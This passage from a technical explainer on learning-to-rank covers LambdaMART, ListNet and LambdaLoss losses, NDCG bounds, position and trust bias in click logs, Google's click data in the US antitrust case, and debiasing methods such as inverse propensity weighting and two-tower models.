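LambdaMART, which Target uses, applies these pushes to boosted decision trees, where each new tree is trained to correct the errors of the earlier ones. Training calculates the current push on every item for every query and fits the next tree to those numbers. The tree splits the items by features, such as price or the number of matching words, so that items with similar pushes end up in the same group, called a leaf.

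Every item in a leaf then gets the same change in score. To find this change, training adds up the pushes in the leaf and divides by the sum of the second derivatives, which measure how quickly the pushes shrink as the scores move. The result is one step of Newton's method, and training multiplies it by a small learning rate.

Suppose a tree splits on a feature that separates A from B and C. The leaf with A has a total push of 0.434 and a second derivative of 0.065, so its full step is about 6.7. The leaf with B and C has a full step of about −5.2. With a learning rate of 0.1, A rises to 0.67, B falls to 1.48 and C falls to 0.48, so one tree is enough to move A past C. But if thousands of pages for other queries also fall into A's leaf, their pushes help determine the leaf's value, and they all rise or fall with A. As Burges points out, LambdaMART can therefore choose a split that worsens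 the ranking for some queries if it helps overall.

A combination of LambdaMART rankers won the main track of a 2010 Yahoo ranking competition, and LambdaMART remained the leading baseline in the papers discussed below.

### ListNet and a bound on NDCG

ListNet works on the whole list instead of pairs. It uses the softmax function to turn the scores into shares that add up to 1, dividing e^score for each item by the sum of e^score over the list. The scores of A, B and C become shares of 0.09, 0.67 and 0.24. In the original version, the labels go through the same function and become target shares of 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. The loss is the cross-entropy between the two sets of shares, which is the sum of −(target share) × log(score share) over the list. The push on each item is its target share minus its score share, so A gets +0.75, B gets −0.55 and C gets −0.20.

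This loss doesn't include positions or discounts, and researchers long thought it had little connection with NDCG. Bruch, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *An Analysis of the Softmax Cross Entropy Loss for Learning-to-Rank*, proved that the two are connected when labels are binary, meaning that every item is either relevant or not. In the version they analyse, each item's target share is its label divided by the sum of all the labels, so relevant items get equal shares.

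The proof starts from an item's rank, which is 1 plus the number of items with higher scores. For each higher-scoring item, e raised to the power of its score minus the original item's score is more than 1. The original item's own term is exactly 1, and all other terms are positive, so the sum over the whole list is at least the rank. This sum equals 1 divided by the item's softmax share, so the share is at most 1/rank. In the example above, A has a share of 0.09 and a rank of 3, and 0.09 is less than 1/3.

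DCG gives a relevant item 1/log₂(1 + rank), which is at least 1/rank and therefore at least the item's share. NDCG is DCG divided by the best possible DCG, which is at most the number of relevant items, so NDCG is at least the average share of the relevant items. A low loss requires those shares to be large, so reducing the loss raises a lower bound on NDCG. If L is the average loss, mean NDCG is at least e^−L. An average loss of 0.5 therefore guarantees a mean NDCG of at least 0.606.

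The guaranteed minimum NDCG can be very low. If a query has ten relevant items, they can't all have more than a tenth of the total share, so the loss can't fall below log 10 and the guaranteed minimum can't exceed 0.1, even for a perfect ranking. The bound is therefore most informative for queries with one or two relevant items.

It also fails for graded labels. Bruch and colleagues suggest that this explains why ListNet does relatively well on binary data, and they tested the idea on two public data sets, Microsoft's Web30K and one from Yahoo's competition. Each has about 30,000 queries with labels from 0 to 4. The researchers made binary versions by changing every label above 0 to 1.

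| Data | ListNet, NDCG@5 | LambdaMART, NDCG@5 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web30K, graded | 0.4672 | 0.4920 | 0.0248 |
| Web30K, binary | 0.7583 | 0.7816 | 0.0233 |
| Yahoo, graded | 0.7290 | 0.7416 | 0.0126 |
| Yahoo, binary | 0.8995 | 0.9056 | 0.0061 |

They report LambdaMART's advantage as a percentage of ListNet's score, and on Web30K it falls from 5.3 to 3.1 per cent. Most of that fall occurs because binary labels raise both scores, while the difference between them hardly changes. On Yahoo's data the difference halves, so the evidence for their explanation is mixed.

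*An Alternative Cross Entropy Loss for Learning-to-Rank* (Bruch, 2019) extends the bound to graded labels by changing the target shares. Its loss, XE-NDCG, makes each share proportional to 2^label minus a number between 0 and 1. If that number is 1, the targets are proportional to the gains in NDCG, and A, B and C get 0.875, 0.125 and 0. The loss then bounds mean NDCG plus a constant, so its guarantee is somewhat weaker than the binary one. Across 100 random training-test splits of each data set's queries, XE-NDCG had a slightly higher average NDCG@5 than LambdaMART, at 0.4823 against 0.4808 on Web30K and 0.7337 against 0.7300 on Yahoo's data. The differences were statistically significant but too small for most users to notice.

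### LambdaLoss: the loss behind LambdaRank

For years, nobody knew whether LambdaRank was reducing a loss, or which one. A set of pushes is the slope of some function only if, for every pair of items A and B, the effect of B's score on A's push equals the effect of A's score on B's push. While the order of the list stays the same, LambdaRank's loss is RankNet's loss for each pair multiplied by that pair's NDCG weight. But changing the scores can reorder the list, which changes the weights.

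To deal with this, Wang and colleagues treat the order as a hidden quantity and use expectation-maximisation, a standard statistical procedure that alternates between two steps. The first step sorts the list by the current scores and calculates the weights. The second holds the weights fixed and changes the model to reduce the weighted sum of RankNet costs. The gradient of the loss in the second step is exactly the one LambdaRank uses, so LambdaRank is a special case of their more general method, LambdaLoss.

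Bruch objects, however, that the loss isn't differentiable, because the weights jump whenever the order changes. In the worked example, the weight on A and B drops from 0.393 to 0.290 the moment A overtakes C. *On Optimizing Top-K Metrics for Neural Ranking Models* (Jagerman, Qin and colleagues, 2022), which shares three authors with the LambdaLoss paper, still describes LambdaRank as a heuristic with an unknown loss. LambdaLoss gives a clear account of each round of training, but it would be too strong to say that LambdaRank smoothly descends a single fixed loss.

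The framework also shows that LambdaRank's loss follows NDCG only loosely. A relevant item in tenth place contributes 29 per cent of its gain to NDCG and loses the other 71 per cent. Wang and colleagues derive the measure that LambdaRank's loss bounds, in which the same item loses 165 per cent of its gain. They propose a tighter loss, NDCG-Loss2, whose weights depend on the distance between two items in the list. For each item, the weights for all the items above it add up to exactly its loss in NDCG.

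In the worked example, NDCG-Loss2 reverses which pair gets more weight. A and C are neighbours, so their weight rises from 0.120 to 0.339, while the weight on A and B falls from 0.393 to 0.103. Both losses push A towards the top, but NDCG-Loss2 puts more weight on moving it past the page directly above it.

The tighter loss did not always give a better ranker. In one software library, with mostly default settings, NDCG-Loss2 raised NDCG@5 on Web30K's test queries from 0.4412 to 0.4494. Wang and colleagues also tried LightGBM, a library that builds larger trees and gives better results overall. With the settings that suited LambdaMART, NDCG-Loss2 reached 0.9874 on the training queries, compared with 0.6423 for LambdaMART. They concluded that NDCG-Loss2 was badly overfitting, which means learning details of the training examples that don't carry over to new queries. Training can therefore push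 NDCG on the training labels almost to its maximum without giving users a better ranking. With settings tuned to limit overfitting, NDCG-Loss2 scored 0.5008 on test queries, below LambdaMART's 0.5074. A mixture of the two losses did best, at 0.5121.

### Corrections for NDCG@K

To train for NDCG@K, which counts only the first K places, Wang and colleagues kept a pair's full weight if at least one of the two items was in the top K, and set it to zero otherwise. Jagerman and colleagues point out that this rule has no theoretical justification. When K is 5, for example, a relevant item in tenth place contributes nothing to NDCG@5, so its whole gain is lost. Yet under this rule the weights on its pairs with the items above it add up to only about 10 per cent of that gain. The rule ignores its pairs with the items in places six to nine, although it has to pass those too.

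Their correction keeps these pairs and multiplies the weight of any pair that has an item below the cut-off by

1 / (1 − 1/log₂(1 + r))

where r is the lower of the two positions. For tenth place the multiplier is 1.41, and the weights then add up to the whole gain.

They tested the corrected loss with a neural network on Web30K and on datasets from Yahoo and the Italian search engine Istella. The table gives NDCG@5 on test queries.

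| Training loss | Web30K | Istella | Yahoo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old rule, K = 5 | 0.4676 | 0.6686 | 0.7034 |
| Corrected, K = 5 | 0.4709 | 0.6761 | 0.7082 |
| Corrected, K = 1 | 0.4740 | 0.6790 | 0.7071 |
| No cut-off | 0.4711 | 0.6762 | 0.7078 |

The correction clearly improves on the old rule. But when the models were tested on NDCG@5, training for K = 5 was no better than training with no cut-off, and the loss designed for NDCG@1 scored highest on two of the three sets. Jagerman and colleagues see the results as evidence that training for a particular metric can improve it. That holds for NDCG@1, since the loss designed for it scored highest on all three sets. The NDCG@5 results fit better with Li and colleagues' finding that the best training target need not be the metric used in the test.

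### When the better item gets the smaller push

Cut-offs also save time, because training can skip pairs in which both items rank below the cut-off. Marcuzzi, Lucchese and Orlando (2023), in *LambdaRank Gradients are Incoherent*, found that skipping these pairs can push a less relevant page up more strongly than a more relevant one. In one of their examples, a page with label 1 ranks first, a more relevant page with label 2 ranks second, and three irrelevant pages follow. Training considers only the pairs that include first place. The first page gets one push down from its comparison with the second page and three pushes up from the irrelevant ones, for a total of +0.152. The second page is in only one pair and gets +0.124, so the next training step will widen the first page's lead over it.

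The pushes are called incoherent when a more relevant item is below a less relevant one and gets a smaller upward push. This can also happen without a cut-off. Suppose that pages with labels 4, 0 and 1 are in first, second and third place, with almost equal scores. The page with label 1 should move up one place, but it gets a push of −0.217, which is further downward than the −0.180 for the page with label 0. LambdaRank pushes the third page down harder because it gives more weight to keeping the page with label 4 out of third place than out of second.

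How often this happens depends on the data. Marcuzzi and colleagues counted the queries in which an item that didn't belong in the top five got a larger push than an item that did belong there but was still ranked outside it. On Istella-X, which has nearly 2,700 documents per query, almost all irrelevant, this affected about 10 per cent of queries after ten trees and 4 per cent after 100. Without a cut-off, the share had fallen to about 2 per cent after ten trees. On Microsoft's data, where about half the documents are relevant, the share stayed below about 1 per cent.

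Their repair, Lambda-eX, takes the items currently in the top K, plus a selection of those that belong there but are missing, and compares them with the whole list. One version chooses the missing items at random. They compared it with LambdaMART using a cut-off three places further down the list than the metric's, as LightGBM's documentation suggests. The values below are NDCG@5 on test queries.

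| Data | LambdaMART with cut-off | Lambda-eX, random | LambdaMART without cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Istella-X | 0.7411 | 0.7517 | 0.7535 |
| Istella-F | 0.6724 | 0.6767 | 0.6762 |
| Istella-S | 0.7042 | 0.7071 | 0.7064 |
| Yahoo | 0.7559 | 0.7559 | 0.7585 |
| Microsoft | 0.5115 | 0.5096 | 0.5122 |

The gains are statistically significant on the three Istella sets, but on the other two sets the random version made no significant difference at this cut-off. The last column suggests that the repair mostly recovers the loss caused by the cut-off, and that a team with enough computing time could drop the cut-off instead. On Istella-X, each tree took about 3.3 seconds to train without a cut-off and about 0.8 seconds with Lambda-eX. The repair doesn't remove the second kind of incoherence, which comes from NDCG's discount.

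### Faulty labels

All these methods treat the labels as correct. How strongly LambdaRank pushes an item up or down a list depends on the labels, scores and positions of the items in that list. A page's contents affect the push only through the features the model uses to calculate the page's score.

Suppose that A really is the best of the three pages, but an error in the logs swapped its label with B's. The scores are still 0, 2 and 1, and the order is still B, C, A, but NDCG is now 0.98 instead of 0.59. B gets a push of +0.138 and A gets −0.034, so training lowers the best page's score even though that page is already in last place. Every calculation is correct, and an engineer watching the training score would see almost nothing left to improve.

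The choice of loss affects how much damage random errors in the training data do. Bruch replaced a growing share of the training labels with random ones, about half of them zeros, and tested the rankers on the original labels. LambdaMART's scores fell faster than XE-NDCG's. The same happened with simulated clicks as the chance of a click on an irrelevant page rose from 5 per cent in 5-point steps. Bruch had predicted this because the limit on how fast the loss can change grows with the square of the list's length for LambdaMART but stays constant for XE-NDCG.

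XE-NDCG also got worse as the noise increased, even though random errors are easier to handle because they partly cancel out over many queries. Errors don't cancel out this way if labels are consistently too high for items that share some feature, such as heavy past exposure. The model can then learn the error as a pattern, and its NDCG will rise on any test set whose labels contain the same error.

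## What does a ranker learn when its labels depend on where items were shown?

Users click more on items shown near the top, so labels based on clicks are too high for whatever the previous ranker favoured. This is called position bias. A ranker trained on these labels learns partly what users want and partly what the previous ranker put near the top.

The position-based click model applies the viewing assumptions behind DCG to clicks. Petrov, Murtagh and Nagesh (2025), in *LLMs for estimating positional bias in logged interaction data*, state it as follows:

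chance of a click = chance that the user examines the position × chance that the user finds the item relevant

The first factor, the examination probability, depends only on the position, and the second, the relevance, depends only on the item and the user. Suppose item P has a relevance of 0.5, meaning that half the people who examine it find it relevant, and is in first place, which everyone examines. Item Q has a relevance of 0.6 but is in third place, which 40 per cent of people examine. P's click rate is 0.50 and Q's is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, so Q gets fewer than half as many clicks as P even though it is more relevant.

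### Evidence that position changes clicks

High click rates at the top of a list are weak evidence that position affects clicks, because a good ranker puts better items there. A clearer test reorders the same items. *Accurately Interpreting Clickthrough Data as Implicit Feedback* (Joachims, Granka and colleagues, 2005) reports such a test with students at Cornell University, who used Google to answer ten questions while a camera tracked their eyes. In the first part of the study, which produced usable recordings of 29 students, the students looked at the first two results almost equally often but clicked on the first far more.

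In the second part, software between the browser and Google changed the order of the results for some students. Among the students with usable recordings, six saw Google's own order, five saw the top two results swapped, and five saw the whole list reversed. None of them suspected anything. Other people judged how promising the short description of each result looked. The table counts the searches in which a student clicked on exactly one of the top two results.

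| Description the judges preferred | Google's order: clicks on first, second | Top two swapped: clicks on first, second |
|---|---|---|
| The one in first place | 19, 1 | 15, 1 |
| The one in second place | 5, 2 | 10, 7 |
| Neither | 9, 1 | 11, 3 |

Position affected clicks, because the description the judges preferred got a larger share of them in first place than in second. In Google's order, it got 19 of 20 clicks in first place and 2 of 7 in second. With the two results swapped, it got 15 of 16 in first place and 7 of 17 in second. When the judges had no preference, the first result got 20 of the 24 clicks across both orders.

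The students responded to quality. In the reversed list, the average position of a clicked result moved down from 2.66 to 4.03, and the number of clicks per search fell from 0.80 to 0.64. Clicks therefore carry information about relevance, but an operator can't treat each click as a simple vote for a result. The size of the effect is uncertain because a handful of students supplied all the clicks in each group. The study's significance test also wrongly treats several clicks by one person as independent evidence.

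The reversed list also shows where the position-based model is too simple. Students who saw it looked at significantly more results, so how far people read depends on what they find as well as on position. They also clicked on worse results. For clicks in the top five places, the judges ranked the clicked result 2.67th best on the page on average when the list was in or near Google's order, and 3.27th best when it was reversed. An item's chance of a click therefore depends partly on its neighbours, which the model ignores.

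Petrov and colleagues provide more recent evidence from Viator, a travel-booking site that shows its results in a grid. They took 8,439 searches from March to May 2025 and had a language model, GPT-4o-mini, grade the relevance of each result from 0 to 100. The model graded each product separately, so the grades could not depend on the order of candidates in a prompt, as they can when a language model ranks a whole list. They then compared click rates for products with the same grade in different places. If products graded 80 got clicks 10 per cent of the time in first place and 5 per cent in another place, they would estimate that users examine that other place half as often as the first.

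The estimates fell much more from the first column to the second than from the third to the fourth. In the second row, the last cell got about 10 per cent more attention than the one to its left, perhaps because it is at the edge of the screen. By the third row, which most people see only after scrolling, the difference between left and right almost disappeared.

These figures come from ordinary logs, in which the ranker set the positions. If the ranker used information about the products that the language model lacked, higher-ranked products may have been better than lower-ranked ones with the same grade, and the method would count that advantage as an effect of position. Petrov and colleagues repeated the estimate separately for excellent, good and fair products and got nearly identical curves. This is reassuring, but a hidden advantage of about the same size in all three groups would also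 produce matching curves.

A result's size, as well as its position, affects how much attention it gets. *Learning to Rank with Variable Result Presentation Lengths* (Knyazev and Oosterhuis, 2025) cites studies in which people were more likely to click on results with longer extracts, and noticed low-ranked results sooner if they were larger. A large result also pushes everything below it further down the screen. Two equally relevant items in second place on different pages can therefore have quite different chances of a click.

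### Trust bias

The Cornell students looked at the first and second results almost equally often, but clicked on the first much more. The position-based model doesn't explain this difference, because it predicts nearly equal numbers of clicks here when the results are equally good. Joachims and colleagues conclude that the students trusted Google to put the best result first, an effect they call trust bias.

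*When Inverse Propensity Scoring does not Work* (2020) describes this effect as a difference between real and perceived relevance. People are more likely to take an item for relevant if it is near the top. With trust bias included, the click model becomes

chance of a click = α × relevance + β

where α and β are numbers that depend on the position. As *Doubly-Robust Estimation for Correcting Position-Bias in Click Feedback* (2022) explains, the formula comes from a two-step picture in which users first examine an item and then decide whether to click, with the second step also depending on the position. The β is the chance that an item gets a click even though it isn't relevant.

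Suppose that P is relevant with probability 0.5 and Q with probability 0.6, and that people click on every relevant item they examine. P is in first place, which everyone examines and where people also click on 30 per cent of irrelevant items, so its click rate is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.65. Q has moved up to second place, which 95 per cent of people examine and where they click on only 5 per cent of irrelevant items, so its click rate is 0.95 × (0.6 + 0.4 × 0.05) = 0.59. Without trust bias, people would not click on irrelevant items, and Q's rate would be 0.57 against 0.50 for P, correctly placing Q ahead. With trust bias, P stays ahead even though people examine the two items almost equally often.

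*Unifying Online and Counterfactual Learning to Rank* (2020) reports that Agarwal and colleagues found this model matched real clicks better than position bias alone. Their data came from services that search people's emails and online files. Someone looking for an email they remember may judge results differently from someone shopping for a tent, so the numbers for one service may not suit another.

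The formula also covers items that nobody sees. *Safe, Efficient, and Robust Reinforcement Learning for Ranking and Diffusion Models* (2025) points out that α and β then add up to zero, so the item gets no clicks however good it is. If β is zero in every position, the formula reduces to the position-based model.

### A better order with a lower score

We can see the effect on NDCG by ranking only P and Q, with their original click rates of 0.50 and 0.24 as linear gains. The order P, Q has a DCG of 0.50 + 0.24/1.585 = 0.65, and the order Q, P has a DCG of 0.24 + 0.50/1.585 = 0.56. The table gives the NDCG of both orders, calculated first from clicks and then from true relevance.

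| Order | NDCG from click rates | NDCG from true relevance |
|---|---|---|
| P, Q (copies the old order) | 1.00 | 0.96 |
| Q, P (correct) | 0.85 | 1.00 |

An engineer who compared the two orders on logged clicks would keep the worse one. Held-out test clicks from the same logs contain the same error, and collecting more clicks doesn't change the ratio of P's clicks to Q's.

Petrov and colleagues may have seen something like this at Viator. They ranked products by the language model's grades and scored the ranking on logged bookings. Its NDCG@10 was 27.44 per cent lower than that of the ranker in service. They attribute most of the difference to position bias, because the language model's ranking scored 0.81 per cent higher on a version of NDCG that weights each search in proportion to the position of the booked product, so that a booking in tenth place counts ten times as much as one in first.

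These weights would favour a challenger even if there were no position bias. The ranker in service has a perfect score for any search where the customer booked the first product, so a challenger can only beat it on the other searches, and it has more room to do so when the customer booked the tenth, where the ranker in service scores only 0.29. BM25, an old formula based on matching words, also gained from the weighting, going from 42.24 per cent behind to 11.20 per cent. The result is consistent with position bias, but it doesn't show how much of the original difference position bias caused.

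### The feedback loop

If the operator deploys the new ranker, its order determines which items get attention next, and the resulting clicks become the next labels. We can extend the example by adding R, the item that was in second place, with a relevance of 0.3, and assuming that 70 per cent of people examine second place. Each round, the operator sorts the three items by their latest click rates and shows them in that order.

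| Round | First place | Second place | Third place |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | P, click rate 0.50 | R, click rate 0.21 | Q, click rate 0.24 |
| 2 | P, click rate 0.50 | Q, click rate 0.42 | R, click rate 0.12 |
| 3 | P, click rate 0.50 | Q, click rate 0.42 | R, click rate 0.12 |

After the first round, Q moves above R. Q is twice as relevant as R, and second place gets only 1.75 times as much attention as third, so Q gets more clicks despite its lower position. But Q is only 1.2 times as relevant as P, and first place gets 1.43 times as much attention as second, so P wrongly stays above Q however many rounds follow. The final order depends on the starting order. If the original ranker had put Q first, Q would have stayed there, with a click rate of 0.60 against 0.35 for P in second place.

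The drop in R's click rate from 0.21 to 0.12 is also misleading. R itself hasn't changed, but a ranker that uses past clicks as an input would treat the drop as a sign that R had become less attractive. Restarting the counts each week, as Target does, wouldn't help Q, because each new week's clicks come from the order that last week's clicks produced. To break the loop, the operator has to show items in other positions or correct the clicks, for example by dividing each click by the examination probability (inverse propensity weighting) or by modelling position separately (a two-tower model).

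This calculation assumes the ranker remembers each item's click rate. Most learned rankers work from features, so the error can spread to items and queries that have no clicks yet. Petrov and colleagues point out that rankers in service often use word-matching scores, so the positions in their logs depend on those scores. Suppose an old ranker favoured pages with the query words in the title, although the average relevance was 0.5 both for those pages and for the others. If people examine the favoured pages 80 per cent of the time and the others 40 per cent, the click rates are 0.40 and 0.20. A new model trained on these clicks learns that a matching title doubles the chance of a click, and it will favour matching titles even on a query that nobody has typed before.

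The new model can learn this without the old positions as an input, because a page's title roughly predicts where the old ranker placed it. Petrov and colleagues warn that new models may "inherit and reinforce" the biases of earlier ones, but they don't follow a system through several rounds to measure how much the error grows.

### Imitating an earlier ranker

Clicks at least contain some information from users. An engineer can instead train a model directly on an older ranker's order, for example to replace a slow system with a faster one that gives similar results. For the three items above, the old order P, R, Q might become labels of 3, 2 and 1. A model that reproduced this order would have an NDCG of 1 on those labels, but only 0.93 by true relevance. The click loop reached a higher NDCG, 0.97, because users' choices moved Q past R, which couldn't happen if the model only imitated the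 old order.

A model that imitates an older ranker can still outperform it. If the old ranker's mistakes are haphazard, a model that fits a general pattern to thousands of its lists will tend to average those mistakes out. But it will reproduce the old ranker's consistent preferences, including any mistaken preference for matching titles.

A ranker that imitates an older one can look accurate when the older one is good. Joachims and colleagues tested a rule that treats a clicked result as better than the next one down if the user didn't click on that one. Every preference the rule produces agrees with the displayed order. In the first part of their study, the rule agreed with the judges 84.1 per cent of the time. But they calculated that it would have been right 62.4 per cent of the time, instead of 50, even if users had always clicked on the first result without thinking. Such clicks contain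 no information about the results, so all of the accuracy above 50 per cent would have come from Google's ranking.

In the second part of the study, the rule was right 75.6 per cent of the time with Google's order, but 66.7 per cent with the top two results swapped and 70.0 per cent with the list reversed. The margins of error overlap, however. Another rule treats a clicked result as better than the results above it that the user skipped. Its accuracy in the three groups was 88.0, 79.6 and 83.0 per cent, with no significant change. All the preferences it produces contradict the displayed order, so a model trained on them learns something it could not learn by copying the old ranker.

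### How Google uses clicks

Search companies say little in public about how they use clicks, but United States v. Google, an antitrust case brought by the US government and 11 states in 2020, forced Google to disclose a good deal. An internal Google presentation released by the US Department of Justice describes the traditional page of ten links as implicitly asking the user "Which result is best?", to which "the answer is a click". In image search, the answer can also be a hover. Tutorial slides on the department's website quote another Google document, which calls the search engine "a mechanism for transferring knowledge from each user to those who follow".

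The US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025) describes Glue, a very large log of Google searches. Glue records the query, the user's location and device type, the results on the page, and what the user did with them, including clicks, hovers and time spent on the page. It includes data from Navboost, which adds up clicks on web results for each query and which a Google witness compared to a giant table. Google builds Navboost from 13 months of searches by users worldwide, and Microsoft's Bing would need more than 17 years to collect as much data.

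RankEmbed and its successor RankEmbedBERT are learned ranking models that interpret a query's meaning, so they can find good pages that lack some of its words. Google trains them on a share of 70 days of search logs and on human raters' scores. The public version of the opinion redacts the size of that share. RankEmbed uses a hundredth of the data earlier ranking models needed and gives better results, especially for unusual queries. This suggests that how a model uses clicks can matter more than how many it has.

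The court found that user data directly improve Google's results at every stage of a search, so Google clearly relies heavily on clicks, though it may not take them at face value. It also uses human raters, and Glue records which results were on the page along with the clicks, which is the kind of information needed to correct for position.

Google's language models depend much less on clicks. Google considered using click data in the first stage of training its Gemini models, when they learn mainly from large amounts of text, but decided the benefit wasn't worth the cost. It does use some "search data" to train a later version that writes the AI Overviews in its search results, but the plaintiffs never established what kind of data or how much.

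The court ordered Google to share the user data behind Glue and RankEmbed with qualified competitors at least twice, but not the models themselves. More than a year later, the work was still unfinished. At a hearing on 30 October 2026, the judge expressed concern about the delay (Koenig, 2026, *Google Search Judge 'Increasingly Concerned' By Fix Delays*). An appeals court will hear arguments in the case in January 2027 (Perlman, 2026, *DC Circ. Tees Up Google, Meta Cases For January Arguments*).

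If competitors receive the data, it will show them which results people chose when Google had set the order. A ranker trained on the raw clicks would learn partly what users want and partly how Google ranks, including any mistakes that position bias has preserved.

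## Can the effect of display position be removed from click data?

An operator who knows how often people look at each position can correct for the effect of position by giving more weight to clicks in positions that few people look at. This correction works well on simulated clicks, but on the largest public collection of real search clicks, the standard methods did little to improve rankings as graded by human judges. Researchers still disagree about why.

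### Inverse propensity weighting

The position-based click model calculates an item's click rate as its relevance multiplied by its examination probability, so dividing the click rate by that probability gives the relevance. For item P in first place, the result is 0.50 / 1 = 0.5. For item Q in third place, where 40 per cent of people look, it is 0.24 / 0.4 = 0.6. Q now ranks ahead of P, which is the true order.

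This is inverse propensity weighting. In practice the system weights single clicks. A click in third place counts as 1 / 0.4 = 2.5 clicks, and a display without a click counts as zero. The chance that a display of Q leads to a click is 0.4 × 0.6, so the average value of a display is

0.4 × 0.6 × 2.5 = 0.6

The 0.4 and the 2.5 cancel regardless of the item's relevance, and the calculation doesn't require knowing whether a particular person looked at the item. The estimate is unbiased, meaning that it is right on average, though any single estimate may still be far off.

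The cancellation also holds in training when the loss multiplies each item's label by something that doesn't depend on the click. In the simplest form of ListNet's loss, each item contributes −label × log(score share), so replacing the true relevance with weighted clicks leaves the average loss unchanged. LambdaRank is harder to correct because it compares pairs of items, and an item without a click may be irrelevant or just unseen.

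The correction depends on the examination probabilities used. If an engineer wrongly estimates 0.6 for third place, Q's relevance comes out as 0.24 / 0.6 = 0.4, and Q stays behind P. A rough estimate can be good enough, since any figure below 0.48 puts Q first. But an estimate that is too low exaggerates Q's relevance. With 0.2, the result is 1.2, which is impossible for a probability and would put Q above an item that everybody wanted.

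Weighting also can't help an item that nobody sees, because it has no clicks to weight, and it fails when people trust the top result too much. In the earlier example of trust bias, dividing by the examination probabilities gives 0.65 / 1 = 0.65 for P and 0.59 / 0.95 = 0.62 for Q, which is still the wrong order. Subtracting β, the chance of a click on an irrelevant item, and then dividing by α gives the correct order, with 0.5 for P and 0.6 for Q, but the engineer now has to estimate two numbers for every position.

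### Noise and clipping

Large weights make the estimates noisy. Suppose Q moves to a position that only 5 per cent of people examine. In 1,000 displays it gets about 30 clicks, each counted as 20, so its estimated relevance is 0.6. By chance it will often get as few as 25 clicks or as many as 35, which gives an estimate of 0.5 or 0.7. In about 15 per cent of such samples, Q's estimate would be below P's true relevance of 0.5. If Q were in first place, its estimate from 1,000 displays would usually be between 0.58 and 0.62.

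Engineers limit this noise by clipping, or replacing any examination probability below some minimum with that minimum. *Unbiased Learning to Rank Meets Reality* (Hager, Deffayet and colleagues, 2024) used a minimum of 0.1 when applying the method to clicks from Baidu. With that minimum, each click in the example counts as 10 instead of 20, which halves the spread of the estimates. It also halves their average, to 0.3, so Q would now almost always rank below P. Clipping reduces random error but adds a consistent error, so it helps only if the noise was doing more harm than this new error does. An operator can also reduce the danger by limiting how far a new ranker may depart from the old one.

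### Estimating the examination probabilities

The most reliable way to measure how position affects clicks is to swap items at random. If an item is randomly shown in first or third place, and its click rate is 0.60 in first and 0.24 in third, then people examine third place 40 per cent as often as first. Only these ratios matter for ranking, because multiplying every item's relevance by the same number doesn't change the order. However, some users see worse results during the test.

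Logs often contain position changes that nobody made to measure the effect of position. For example, a site may have tested two rankers at once that put the same page in different places. Researchers call using these changes intervention harvesting. One version compares clicks at neighbouring positions and multiplies the ratios. If items in second place get 70 per cent of the clicks they get in first, and items in third place get 57 per cent of those they get in second, then people examine third place about 40 per cent as often as first. Other versions compare every position with one fixed position, or use all pairs of positions.

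Harvested changes aren't necessarily random. A shop may move sunscreen up in July because more people want it, and the method would count the extra demand as an effect of position. Hager and colleagues think the position changes in their Baidu data probably came from choices of this kind.

Another method, regression-based expectation-maximisation, compares items with similar features, so it doesn't need the same item to appear in two places. It alternates between estimating relevance and estimating examination. If the current estimates for Q are a relevance of 0.6 and an examination probability of 0.4, and Q is displayed but not clicked, there is still a 47 per cent chance that it was relevant and the user didn't look. The method uses 0.47 as the label for that display, whereas naive training would use 0.

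### Dual learning and two-tower models

The dual learning algorithm estimates relevance and examination together by applying inverse weighting twice. To train the ranker, it divides clicks by the current examination estimates. To train the examination model, it divides clicks by the current relevance estimates, taken relative to the item in first place. Suppose the relevance estimates for P and Q are correct. Clicks on Q get a weight of 0.5 / 0.6 = 0.83, so Q's click rate of 0.24 becomes 0.20. This is 40 per cent of P's click rate of 0.50, which is the correct examination rate for third place.

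Two-tower models are more common in industry. One neural network, or tower, calculates a relevance score from the query and the item. The other calculates a position score, sometimes also using the type of device or the size of the result on the screen. Training adds the two scores and turns the sum into a predicted chance of a click:

1 / (1 + e^−(relevance score + position score))

After training, the operator ranks items by the relevance score alone. *Unidentified and Confounded?* (Hager, Zoeter and de Rijke, 2025) lists Airbnb, Yandex and YouTube among the services whose engineers have described using such models.

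Adding scores in this way multiplies the odds of a click by a fixed number for each position. In the position-based click model, the multiplier also depends on the item's relevance. If everyone examines first place and 40 per cent of people examine third, moving an item from first to third multiplies its odds by 0.21 if its relevance is 0.6, but by 0.38 if its relevance is 0.1. A two-tower model has only one number for third place, so it can't fit both items exactly. The mismatch is small when clicks are rare.

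### When position and relevance cannot be separated

Both methods can produce a wrong answer that fits the clicks perfectly. Suppose the old ranker always put P first and Q third. The logs then contain only two click rates, 0.50 for P and 0.24 for Q, and several explanations fit Q's rate.

| Examination probability of third place | Relevance of Q | Click rate of Q | More relevant item |
|---|---|---|---|
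| 1.0 | 0.24 | 0.24 | P |
| 0.6 | 0.40 | 0.24 | P |
| 0.4 | 0.60 | 0.24 | Q |
| 0.3 | 0.80 | 0.24 | Q |

Even a billion more clicks of the same kind would not rule out any row. Dual learning could stay in the first row as easily as the third. If it starts with relevances of 0.50 and 0.24 and equal examination probabilities, each half of the procedure leaves those values unchanged. The model is not what statisticians call identifiable, because more than one set of parameters fits the data.

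The problem can be solved if one item appears in both first and third place. If item S has a click rate of 0.30 in first place and 0.12 in third, the examination probability of third place has to be 0.4, and Q's relevance has to be 0.6. Not every item needs to move, because one item that appears in both first and second place and another that appears in both second and third are enough to connect all three positions. But if no item moves between the top three places and places four to ten, the data can't show how the two groups compare.

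Hager, Zoeter and de Rijke proved that similar items can do the same job as identical ones when the relevance tower works from features. If pages with nearly the same features appear in first and third place, the model has to give them nearly the same relevance, so it has to put the difference in their clicks down to position. They derive a limit on the remaining uncertainty about the difference between two position scores:

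uncertainty ≤ 2 × L × distance

The distance is how far apart the two pages' features are, and L is the fastest rate at which the tower's output can change with the features. With L = 2 and a distance of 0.1, the uncertainty is at most 0.4, so the odds for one position relative to the other could be off by a factor of up to 1.5.

Adding features moves items further apart, and a deep network allows L to be large, so both make it harder to separate relevance from position. Using fewer features or a simpler network makes this easier, but the model may then fit users' behaviour less well. Adding inputs to the position tower also requires more overlap, because the data have to connect all combinations of their values. For example, five positions, three content types and two device types make 30 combinations.

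### How the old ranker affects a two-tower model

Earlier researchers had noticed that two-tower models performed worse when the clicks came from a better ranker, which would be a problem for any company that keeps improving its search. They attributed this to good rankers putting relevant items at the top, which makes position and relevance hard to tell apart.

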